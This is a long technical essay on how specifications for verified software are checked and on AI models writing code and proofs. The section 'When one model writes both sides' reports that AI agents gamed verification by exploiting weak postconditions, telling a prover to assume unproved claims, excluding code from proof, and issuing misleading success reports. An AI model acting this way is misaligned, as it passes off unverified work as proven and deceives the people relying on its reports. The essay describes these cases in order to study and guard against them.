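Leveson's alternative is to look for dangerous behaviour before writing the requirements. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, bases her account of accidents on systems theory and includes social and organisational factors. From it she developed a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats an accident as a failure to control a process, even if no component breaks. An analyst works through four steps:

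1. List the losses to avoid, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control loops, showing which people and machines give commands and what feedback they get.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Turn the answers into constraints, and look for ways in which the system could break them.

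The chemical safety expert Trevor Kletz described an accident at a plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into its condenser. The specification given to the programmers required the computer to leave everything as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong. One day, just after adding catalyst, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As specified, it sounded the alarm and left the cooling water at its low starting level. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

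The hazard is catalyst in the reactor without enough cooling. Two of the commands give this table:

| | Open the water valve | Open the catalyst valve |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Dangerous if catalyst is in the reactor | Safe |
| Given | Safe | Dangerous if water isn't flowing |
| Wrong time | Dangerous if it comes after the catalyst | Dangerous if it comes before the water |
| Stopped too soon | Dangerous if the valve opens only partway | Safe |

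Two constraints follow fairly directly. Catalyst may enter only while enough water is flowing, and the water must keep flowing fast enough for as long as the reaction needs cooling, whatever other faults occur. The second conflicts with the instruction to leave everything as it was, so the analyst would find the error before anybody wrote the program.

The fourth step also covers equipment and people. If the computer tracks only its own command to open the water valve, a stuck valve breaks the constraint, so the system needs a flow meter. If the operators go to check the gearbox when the alarm sounds, nobody may be watching the reactor's temperature. STPA and formal verification can be used together, because once the constraints are precise, a verifier can prove that the program obeys them.

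Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more hazards than older methods, which mostly start from the failure of a component. Leveson and her colleagues report comparisons in which STPA found everything the older methods found and more, but they developed STPA. In a controlled experiment with students, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found significant differences between STPA and two older methods in effectiveness, but not in ease of use. Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision avoidance system. Both methods found most types of hazard, but STPA found more software hazards and the older method found more component failures.

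Counting hazards is also an imperfect test, because a longer list may contain more trivial entries and nobody has a complete list to compare it with. This evidence doesn't show that systems designed with STPA have fewer accidents, which would be very difficult to measure. But it suggests that engineers who use STPA should keep their component analyses.

### What verified software adds to a safe system

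John Rushby accepts much of this criticism. In *What Use is Verified Software?* (2007), he concedes that users care about systems and have little direct interest in whether programs are correct. But he thinks we have the "luxury" of accidents caused by interactions only because components are now so reliable that they are seldom the main cause. If engineers stopped checking components because recent accidents had other causes, accidents caused by faulty components could become common again.

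He treats a proof as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. The proof usually needs support from other evidence, such as tests. Proofs and tests are less independent than they look, because testers often work out the expected results from the same specification the verifiers used. Bev Littlewood and David Wright found that passing harder tests can sometimes make an assessor more suspicious of the expected results instead of more confident in the system. This does not happen if the proof supports an unconditional claim that the program perfectly meets its full specification.

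A proof that the code meets its specification doesn't remove doubt about the specification. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the specification is right, and that a wrong one would make the system fail whenever it was needed. Even with a perfect proof, the assessor should expect a failure probability of 1 in 100. Rushby gives less than 1 in 1,000 as an example of a target for a nuclear plant's protection system. Most specification errors are less drastic than the one supposed here, but after the proof, an hour on the specification is probably more useful than another hour on the code.

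Proofs of modest properties can also help indirectly. A proof that a program never divides by zero has to cover every possible execution, so attempting one may reveal a situation that neither the developers nor the testers imagined. Rushby suspects this is why automated analysis found bugs in avionics code that had already passed the checks for the highest level of certification. Such bugs also show that those checks were not thorough enough. He would also use these tools earlier, to calculate what a set of requirements implies while engineers can still change the requirements easily.

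Daniel Jackson, Millett and colleagues, who edited a National Academies report on dependable software, also want engineers to shape the design around the safety argument from the start. In her column, Leveson had attributed the opposite view to their report. When they objected, she reread it, said she had been mistaken and apologised.

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains, is a good example of what verification can contribute. The developers wrote the safety-critical software in the B method, which requires a proof of each refinement step from specification to code. They wrote more than 100,000 lines of B, proved about 28,000 statements and generated 86,000 lines of Ada. They reported finding no bugs in the proved software during later testing or the first period of operation.

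Besides the proofs, Line 14 had processors that used a special encoding to detect hardware faults, and platform doors that kept people off the track. A railway tunnel also suits formal methods unusually well, because trains can move only along the rails and engineers control most of what else can be there. The engineers could build parts of Line 14's environment to make their assumptions true, which Boeing could not do with pilots.

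Aviation standards treat the two problems separately. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Developers must show that the high-level software requirements comply with the system requirements, the low-level requirements with the high-level ones, and the code with the low-level ones. Reviewers following these rules should notice an omission like the missing altitude clause in Mars Polar Lander's software requirements. If developers add a requirement that doesn't come from a higher level, they must report it to the people responsible for the system's safety.

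Its supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify the method and every assumption, and some tests on the target computer are still required. If they use proofs instead of measuring how much of the code their tests have exercised, they must also show that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. The original rule for MCAS could pass that check, since it gives a command for every angle the sensor can report. The system's safety assessment, which engineers carry out under other guidelines, covers whether one sensor is enough and how quickly pilots will react.

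## How specifications are checked, and what a proof then adds

Developers can look for mistakes in a specification before anyone proves a program against it. Rushby divides this work into checking internal consistency, meaning that the specification doesn't contradict itself, and checking external fidelity, meaning that it describes what people want or, for a domain assumption, how the world is. A machine can do much of the consistency checking. Nobody can prove the fidelity of the topmost specification, so people examine it in several ways until they are satisfied.

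### Internal consistency

The easiest way to check a specification is to run a typechecker, a program that compares each name's use with its declaration. Typecheckers can catch a function given too many arguments, and some catch much more. In the specification language PVS, an author might declare squaring as a one-to-one function on the whole numbers, including negative ones. PVS then requires a proof that i × i = j × j implies i = j. That is false for 2 and −2, so the author finds the mistake before anyone writes a program.

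A specification can pass a typechecker and still contradict itself. An example that meets all its conditions at once, even an unrealistic one, rules this out. No list meets the conditions of the sorting theorem that required at most 100 items and at least 1,000. Rushby and Friedrich von Henke verified an algorithm that keeps the clocks of several computers in step even when some are faulty, starting from axioms about what counts as a good clock. A clock that keeps perfect time and that other computers can read without error should satisfy those axioms, but another researcher showed that it didn't, because Rushby and von Henke had written < in one place where ≤ would have been better. Their axioms were consistent, so the theorem wasn't vacuous, but it didn't cover perfect clocks. Another of Rushby's specifications did turn out to contradict itself.

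Contradictions and vacuous conditions also get past careful readers of specifications. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, cites the example of a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers digital money. The contract was already in use when its owner, Notional Finance, found in January 2022 that someone could spend the same money twice. Its developers had verified it, but part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed this.

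### External fidelity

A specification of descending order is perfectly consistent, so a user who wants ascending order needs other checks. Each method suits some errors better than others:

| Method | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the assumptions can be met | Vacuous theorems | A consistent specification of the wrong thing |
| Running the specification on examples | False formulas, cases left out by mistake | Anything outside the examples |
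| Proving expected consequences | Underspecified and false specifications | Requirements nobody thought of |
| Altering the program or specification and rerunning the proof | Underspecified and vacuous specifications | A mistake that program and specification share |
| Independent review | Missing subjects, such as timing; doubtful domain assumptions | Small slips in long formulas |
| Standard test suites | Misreadings of a published standard | Mistakes in the suite, and whatever the standard leaves open |

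Running a specification takes little effort if the notation allows it. The faulty specification of ML-KEM in libcrux turned 0 into 832, so one worked example would have exposed the error. CompCert's theorem depends on a formal definition of C, and Campbell built an executable version of that definition in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*. *A Formal C Memory Model for Separation Logic* checks another formal account of C through type checks, proofs of expected properties and trial runs on small programs. Rushby warns that a specification that runs tends to turn into a program. For example, a sorting specification might say "the output is in order and contains the same numbers", which can't be run directly. To make it run, the author has to choose a sorting method, and can then make mistakes in programming it.

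A tester can still check a particular output against such a specification. Goldweber and colleagues do this with small proofs about single cases. For example, a tester tries to prove that a sorting specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. If the specification requires only ordered output, this attempt fails. The tester can then prove that the specification accepts that output, which gives a concrete example of the error. A tester can check a precondition in the same way, by proving that it allows an ordinary input. An attempt to prove that 1,001 was an acceptable sum for JALR would have failed and drawn attention to SP1's narrow assumption.

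Rushby also challenges specifications with general statements that ought to follow from them. Sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once:

sort(sort(x)) = sort(x)

A specification that requires only ordered output doesn't guarantee that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. A program could meet it by turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 and turning 1, 2, 3 into an empty list. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, the guarantee holds for plain numbers but not for emails sorted by sender, because a second sort might rearrange one person's emails. The specification's author then has to decide whether that matters.

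For control systems, Matthew Jaffe and Nancy Leveson proposed a more systematic set of questions. For example, if one rule covers heights below 50, other rules must cover heights of 50 or more and the case where no height reading arrives. Rushby reports Lutz's finding that a checklist based on Jaffe and Leveson's work would have identified over 75% of the safety-critical faults that testers discovered on Voyager and Galileo. Reviewers who don't yet know which faults to expect might find fewer.

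Another method is to break the program on purpose and rerun the proof. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification this way. They switched off the check for repeated requests, and the proof still passed. Goldweber and colleagues alter the specification instead, because specifications are shorter than programs and a tool can often work out which of two is stricter. Their tool makes one small change at a time, such as replacing ≤ with <, discards any change that makes the specification weaker or vacuous, and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes, the program satisfies a stricter specification than the original, and a person has to decide whether the original was deliberately looser. The tool may find nothing if the program and the specification share a mistake. It also seems unlikely to supply a missing clause, since swapping one operator in "the output is in order"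 won't produce a requirement about which numbers the output contains.

A cruder check works better for missing clauses. It looks for postconditions that never mention the input or that leave part of the output unconstrained, and it took about 300 lines of code. Goldweber and colleagues applied all their methods to six verified systems built by others. They found ten errors in the specifications, which the developers confirmed, and the crude check gave the first hint of five of them. Two of those five were in an encryption library from Amazon, whose specification allowed the encryption program to return a single zero byte for any message. The program itself appeared to be right, as IronFleet's was, so users had no reason to notice the errors in the specification.

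If users care about time but the specification has no term for it, a person has to notice the omission, because none of these tools would. Rushby recommends review by people who know the problem, but they often need a specialist to explain the notation, and the specialist may describe what the author meant instead of what the formula requires. In *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990), Anthony Hall of the British software company Praxis recommended paraphrasing the specification in ordinary language, showing clients what follows from it, and animating it so that they could see how the system would behave.

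Reviewers are less good at checking details. The clock algorithm that Rushby and von Henke verified already had a published proof, with five lemmas and a main theorem. They found that the theorem and four of the lemmas were false as stated, although referees had accepted the paper and other researchers often cited it. These errors were in a proof, but a long specification is probably no easier to read.

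A standard test suite adds some independence, because somebody outside the project worked out the expected answers. The RISC-V suite, for example, exposed SP1's error with JALR. But most systems don't implement a published standard, so they have no such suite.

### When another proof relies on the specification

A specification also gets tested when somebody else has to use it. In *The Science of Deep Specification*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017) call a specification "deep" if it is rich, formal, live and two-sided. According to slides from their project (DeepSpec, 2019), a rich specification expresses precisely what complex software should do, and a formal one is mathematically rigorous. A specification is live if a machine checks it against the actual code and not only a model. It is two-sided if both the people who implement a component and the people who use it have worked with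 the specification.

Suppose one team verifies a sorting program. Another team verifies a lookup program that sorts a list and then finds a number in it by binary search. The lookup team wants to prove that the search finds every number that was in the original list, and relies on the sorting specification to do so. Most of the errors in that specification will now stop one of the teams:

- If it requires only ordered output, the lookup team gets stuck, because the sorted list might be empty.
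- If its assumptions contradict each other, the lookup team gets stuck, because nobody can use a theorem without first showing that its assumptions hold.
- If it excludes lists with repeated numbers, the lookup team gets stuck unless its own lists never contain any.
- If it requires descending order, the sorting team can't prove its ascending program.

The vacuous theorem about SP1's SLTI instruction would have caused the same trouble for anyone who tried to use it in a proof about a whole run.

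If both teams succeed, they can combine their proofs. The sorting program meets the sorting specification, and the lookup works with any program that meets it, so the lookup works with this sorting program. The combined theorem doesn't include the sorting specification, so any mistakes left in the specification, such as failing to specify the order of one person's emails, can't make the theorem false. People therefore no longer need to trust the specification, although they would have to review it again before using the sorting program for something else.

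*From C to Interaction Trees* (2018) describes a small example of verified code, a server written in C that communicates with several clients. The verifiers proved that the C program follows a detailed model of the server, and that the model satisfies a simpler specification in which the server deals with one client at a time. A reader needs only the simpler specification to learn what the server does.

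Connecting two existing projects is harder. CertiKOS is a verified operating system kernel written in C, so its proofs depend on a definition of C, as CompCert's do. The two definitions didn't match, because CompCert's was developed to prove a compiler correct, which doesn't require everything that verifying a kernel does.

The specifications at the two ends of the chain have a proof on only one side. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes the lower end for drivers, the programs that let an operating system control devices such as network cards. The verifiers have a proof that their compiler preserves the meaning of a driver down to Arm's official description of its processors. They have to trust that the chip matches that description and that the device behaves as they have modelled it. They also have to trust the proof tools and an unverified linker, which joins the driver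 to other code. The specification at the upper end describes what the whole system does for its users. No further proof relies on it, so only people can find its errors.

### Where the checking stops

People make mistakes in formal statements, so the formal statements used to check a specification need checking too. For example, the equation sort(sort(x)) = sort(x) also holds for a function that always returns an empty list. A specification that mistakenly required an empty list would therefore pass Rushby's challenge, and so would one that required descending order. One could add a property to exclude these cases, but that property could also be mistaken.

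Checking therefore never gives certainty, but it can still find errors. An error goes undetected only if every check allows it. For example, requiring that 3, 1, 2 become 1, 2, 3 rules out both returning an empty list and sorting in descending order. A person can see that this example is what they want without needing another formal statement to check it. Checks help because they are simpler than the specification and go wrong in different ways. They help less if the author derives them all from the same misunderstanding.

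So the regress has to end with statements that people can compare directly with what they want or with the world. To check the assumption that people enter a park only through the barrier, somebody looks at the fence. What people want is harder to settle. Ladkin and Sieker quote Michael Jackson's advice about the zoo turnstile, which is to stop asking why at the limits of the customer's authority and responsibility. A developer who keeps asking why the zoo charges for admission might conclude that its owners should let visitors in free and sell advertising on the cages, or demolish the zoo and build houses. The customer is the manager in charge of admissions, who is responsible for how visitors are treated on their way in but has no authority to scrap the turnstile or abolish the entrance fee.

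That is a sensible rule for a developer, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer is right. In Smith's story of the President and the weapons designers, each person may have stayed within their authority. Goldweber and colleagues accept a similar limit for their tools, writing that when testing specifications "human intuition is always the final oracle".

### What agreement between two descriptions is worth

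A proof only compares two descriptions, but their agreement is evidence that both are right if mistakes in one would have differed from mistakes in the other. A proof can therefore add more than Smith's term "relative consistency" may suggest. An example with invented numbers will illustrate how strong this evidence can be.

Suppose that 20% of programs and 10% of specifications are wrong, independently of each other. A right specification accepts every right program and no wrong ones. A wrong specification rejects every right program. When the program and the specification are both wrong, they agree a tenth of the time. Out of 10,000 pairs:

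| Program | Specification | Pairs | Pairs with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 800 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 1,800 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 200 | 20 |

Verifiers find proofs for 7,220 pairs, and the program is wrong in 20 of those, or about 0.3%, down from 20% before the proof. Of the proved pairs, the specification is also wrong in only those 20, so the proof is good evidence that the specification is right as well.

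However, this assumes that people discard every pair whose first proof attempt fails. In practice they keep working until they have a proof. If they always treat the specification as right and adjust the program until it fits, all 10,000 pairs end up with a proof. In 1,000 of these the specification is wrong, and since no right program satisfies a wrong specification, the program is wrong too. So 10% of the proved programs are wrong. The proof has halved the error rate, whereas discarding the failed pairs would have divided it by about 70.

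The difference depends on what people do after a failure. About 35% of the failed attempts (980 of 2,780) involve a wrong specification. If the verifiers check the original standard or ask the customer each time, and this corrects nine out of ten of those specifications, 98 wrong ones remain. Adding the 20 that agreed with their programs from the start gives 118 wrong programs in 10,000, or 1.2%. With these numbers, wrong programs are more than eight times as common if the verifiers instead treat the specification as the standard for judging the program, which Smith warned against.

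Independence matters as much. Suppose one person writes both the specification and the program, and every wrong specification comes from a misreading that also affects the program. Of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 contain the same mistake twice and pass, 8,000 are right on both sides and pass, and 1,000 fail because only the program is wrong. So 1,000 of the 9,000 proved programs are wrong, or 11%. De Millo and colleagues were therefore right to care whether people had derived the specification and the program separately, though complete independence is rare and even partial independence helps.

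Underspecification breaks the assumption that a wrong specification rejects every right program. In the extreme case, all 1,000 wrong specifications are so weak that they accept any program. Then 8,200 pairs get a proof at the first attempt, and 200 of those programs (2.4%, instead of 0.3%) are wrong. The proof also stops being evidence that the specification is right. Of the 8,200 specifications that passed, 1,000 are wrong, or 12%, slightly more than the 10% before anyone attempted a proof, because weak specifications pass more easily than good ones. Checks that look for weakness, such as altering the program, are therefore most useful when a proof has succeeded and nobody has a reason to look further.

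### Reliability without proof

Most software has never had a proof of any kind. In a 1996 talk, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare answered that programmers use much the same methods as other engineers. They manage their projects strictly, inspect designs, run large numbers of carefully chosen tests, and keep removing errors from products already in wide use. They also over-engineer, for instance by making a program check its own data while it runs. Hoare thought that formal methods had played only a small direct part in making software reliable, but that they had given programmers concepts for understanding what they were doing.

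Inspectors, testers and users all compare a program with something other than the text it came from, so they provide some of the independence that a proof needs. Users also compare it with what they want, which no proof can do, but they can report an error only after it has affected someone. Pierce (2018), in a talk also called *The Science of Deep Specification*, similarly credits better programming languages, unit tests and stable platforms with making software work, and then asks about secure software. Years of ordinary use are weaker evidence of security, because attackers look for the cases that ordinary users never reach.

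Hall argued in 1990 that the main benefit of formal methods comes before any proof. Two of the seven myths he disputed were that formal methods can guarantee perfect software and that they are all about proving programs correct. He replied that nobody can be certain a specification fits the real world, and that formal methods work largely by making people think hard about a system early. He also rejected the claims that formal methods raise costs and that clients can't understand them. Hall relied mostly on his own company's projects, so his article is better evidence that formal methods can work than that they usually do.

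Recent practice fits both views. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US defence research programme, holds that most software doesn't need verification. It recommends verifying components that many other systems depend on for security, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic algorithms. *Project Everest* (2025) looks back on almost nine years of such work by Microsoft Research, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The team set out to build verified drop-in replacements for the software that secures web connections.

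Other engineers use specifications without trying to prove the whole program. Microsoft Research's *DeepTest* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents and symbolic analysis tools to infer preconditions, postconditions and invariants from existing code, and then generates tests from them. Its developers applied it to MSQuic, a networking library that Windows and many online services use. If a program consistently does the wrong thing, a specification inferred from it may require the wrong thing too. DeepTest also records which code implements which ordinary-language requirement. Those requirements came from people, so a disagreement between them and the code can reveal a mistake that a specification inferred from the code alone would repeat.

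## Code and proofs written by AI

Verified software has been rare mainly because proofs took people so long to write. AI models can now write many of them, as they did for lean-zip. Nobody has to trust the model, because a proof assistant rejects any proof with a wrong step. But the proof assistant can't check whether the specification describes what people want. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the main task left for people.

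In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe this division of labour on cryptographic code. They translated Rust programs into Lean and gave some of the theorems to AI provers. One prover, Aleph, proved two theorems about a function that sets how much a cryptographic procedure shrinks its data in each round. The theorems show that the function's result never exceeds either of two limits. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, so the theorems don't rule out a version that never shrinks the data. People still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants. Klaus and colleagues base this account on two theorems and some informal experiments, and expect the division to shift.

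### How well current systems write verified code

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description, a reference program, a reference specification and tests. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but proved only 4.9% of the reference programs correct in one attempt.

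Proving improved quickly. Shanker announced in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (December 2025) that Harmonic's prover had settled 183 of the 189 theorems, proving 160 and disproving 23. Logical Intelligence now claims 100% on its *Aleph Prover* page. Both companies were describing their own products.

Independent researchers found similar progress on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in which a system must write the specification, the program and the proofs. In the original evaluation, the best system completed one task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested AI agents that could search Lean's libraries and revise their work. The agents completed up to 59 tasks by the benchmark's own measure, which requires a specification provably equivalent to the reference one. By a looser measure without this requirement, they succeeded on up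 to 96.2% of the tasks whose starting material was sound.

Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 tasks built from real software projects, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best of four agent configurations fully solved 27 tasks, and ten tasks were not fully solved by any of the four. Agents sometimes replaced a reference algorithm with a simpler one that satisfied the same specifications and was easier to verify. This is allowed, but the simpler algorithm may be slower than the original.

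Scores also depend on how much help the model gets. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program for each Verina task and then try up to 50 times to prove it correct, with only Lean's error messages as feedback. It succeeded on 29 of the 189 tasks. One of the agents that did well on CLEVER used the same model, so tools probably account for much of the difference.

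Most of these results measure how well a system proves a statement it has been given. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), for instance, uses five benchmarks, including CLEVER, Verina and Vero, and supplies the theorem in every case. A high score is therefore little evidence that a system could have worked out what to prove.

### The intent gap

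In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical AI-written program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, but the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which would leave 1, 3, 4. The gap has existed as long as programming has, but people now accept AI-written code faster than anyone can review it, and the code usually looks right.

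Lahiri proposes "intent formalization", which means having AI translate an informal request into statements that a machine can check. These can be more or less ambitious:

| Form | Example | How a machine checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | Runs the program once |
| Code contract | Every number in the result occurs once in the input | Checks the condition each time the program runs |
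| Logical contract | The same condition, for every possible list | Proves it before the program runs |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of a message format | Generates the program from the description |

A team can start with a few tests where the request is ambiguous and go further only where reliability matters more. Lahiri distinguishes this approach from autoformalization, which aims to translate a complete text into logic, whereas a user's request is rarely complete.

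Even his own illustration shows how hard this is. His contract for removing duplicates requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input appear in the result. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4. But it allows 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result.

The experiments he surveys are mostly on benchmark problems. In one, researchers asked language models to write postconditions from English descriptions of Java functions, and the postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's behavior as it runs, had missed some of these bugs. Its conditions can describe only what the program does, while an English description may also show what the program should do.

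Another experiment tested TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and has the user check an output for those inputs. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, the user might have to decide whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. Among the 15 professional developers in the experiment, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the experiment had few participants and used small problems.

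### Scoring a generated specification

A good specification accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one. Tests can check both, even before anyone has written the program. Lahiri gives a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It has two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- No element occurs twice in the result.

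For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. To score the specification, one alters this answer in several ways and counts how many of the wrong answers it rejects:

| Result | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
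| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification accepts the right answer but rejects only two of the four wrong ones. The corrected version requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. The score depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. If the tester had made wrong answers only by adding elements, GPT-4's version would have scored 100%. Across the full set of specifications, this kind of automated scoring found three that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent.

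Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found a good source of realistic wrong answers. On Codeforces, a programming competition site, contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it. The researchers turned 581 Codeforces problems into tasks, each requiring a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust. They tested each postcondition on an average of 78 correct and 55 wrong outputs, and each precondition on valid and invalid inputs. Agents had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task:

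| Model | Accepted everything correct | Also rejected everything wrong | Share of the first group that failed to reject something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, matters most for proofs, because a specification that accepts wrong results doesn't make a proof fail, so the flaw can go unnoticed. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a quarter of the specifications that accepted every correct result also accepted at least one wrong result. Newer models probably do better.

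Some of that looseness is harmless. A precondition that lets in invalid inputs only makes the program handle more cases. The dangerous mistake in a precondition is excluding valid inputs, and Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a binary search whose precondition rules out repeated numbers. (Researchers call the two properties soundness and completeness, but Lahiri uses the names the opposite way round from the creators of this benchmark and Verina, so scores under the same name may measure different things.)

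Writing the specification can be harder for a model than writing the program. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification for 187 of the problems on which the researchers could also test its code, yet it solved 153 of those 187 in Python. Results are also much worse in some notations. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that 25 open-weight models, each asked to specify 26 systems, produced a specification that passed a model checker in at most 8.6% of runs.

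### Errors in the reference answers

Verina and CLEVER score a generated specification by comparing it with one that people wrote, so the score is only as reliable as the human-written specification. For Verina, Ye and colleagues first try to prove how the two are related, and use tests if they can't. CLEVER requires a proof that the two are equivalent.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes one of the 23 Verina theorems that its prover disproved. The task is to find the k most frequent numbers in a list. The postcondition requires equally frequent numbers to appear in the order they first occur in the list, but the reference program doesn't always do that. The prover's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2, where 4 and 1 both occur twice. Harmonic blames the postcondition for the mismatch.

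CLEVER had far more errors. Sosso and colleagues found arguable mistakes in the reference specifications of 80 of its 161 tasks, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 13 other tasks, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so an agent could fail by choosing a different one from the reference. The researchers asked Claude for all the reasonable readings of 105 tasks on which it hadn't yet matched the reference. It wrote 290 specifications, of which 15 matched the reference. The agents judged that their specifications were reasonable readings for up to 98.8% of the tasks, and the researchers inspected the best agent's work.

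People who were carefully preparing specifications for publication got about half of them wrong. These specifications had presumably been used little before the agents tried to prove things about them, and the error rate may be lower for specifications that other verifiers have relied on. Still, this result gives little reason to treat a human-written specification as the standard by default.

An equivalence test also passes two specifications that are both impossible to satisfy. For Vero, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification can't be satisfied or that the reference program is wrong. This exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

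### When one model writes both sides

A proof is much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the program and its specification share mistakes. If a model misreads a request, it may well make the same mistake in both, and the proof will then succeed.

Asking the model to review its own specification helps only partly. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its specifications that tests had shown to be wrong. It caught 142 and approved the other 49, so the review was useful but could not replace tests.

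A model that has to deliver a proof can make the task easier by loosening a postcondition or adding an assumption until the checker accepts the result. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a safeguard against models that replace a postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model received rewards when a verifier accepted its programs. It learned to exploit postconditions that were too weak to define the task. In one exercise, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. That program was correct, but a program that exploits a weak postcondition can pass verification and still be wrong.

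*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent writing security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. When the agent couldn't prove something, it told the prover to assume it. A human reviewer noticed, and the researchers banned this. The agent then excluded many parts of the code from proof. The researchers couldn't ban that, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

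In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote verified programs for checking the answers of automated solvers, including 87,245 lines of Rust. One checker passed verification even though the code around it could print the wrong verdict. Another tool reported full success even though its rules allowed a spurious proof. An agent also found that one of its own tests compared no files because the file names were wrong. These look more like ordinary mistakes than evasion, but users would have received the same misleading report either way. The paper concludes that only checks the agent can't influence count as evidence.

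These cases show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Some of the problem is easy to prevent. *RAIN* (2026) describes a system that records the theorem before the agent starts and rejects the proof if the statement has changed or new axioms have appeared. The system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares the submitted specification with the original and catches any clause that the agent has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. Such checks stop the agent that writes the program from changing a good specification, but they don't detect one that was wrong from the start. They would have accepted SP1's vacuous theorem about SLTI, which a different AI agent later helped to find.

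### A formula about the Fresnel integrals

Mathematicians face the same problem when AI translates their statements into formal ones. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives an example from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by NIST. Formula 7.13.5 concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integrals (the points where these functions equal 0). To check the formal version, the system translated it back into ordinary language, and the result was judged faithful to the original. But a review of the proof showed that the theorem was vacuous because two assumptions about the zeros, one about completeness and one about order, contradicted each other.

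Such assumptions can easily contradict each other. The Fresnel integrals are odd functions, so if z is a zero then −z is too, at the same distance from 0. A list therefore cannot contain every zero and also have each zero strictly further from 0 than the one before, although both assumptions sound natural.

The researchers responded with a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless statement and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The test can't detect a theorem whose assumptions are consistent but describe the wrong problem.

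### Ordinary practice or misplaced assurance

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that proofs should become a normal part of judging AI-written code. A program with a bug that affects one in 10,000 random inputs will still pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. They also wrote Lean specifications for six bugs that the test suites of widely used Python libraries had missed. Half the specifications were 28 lines or shorter, and each one rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired version.

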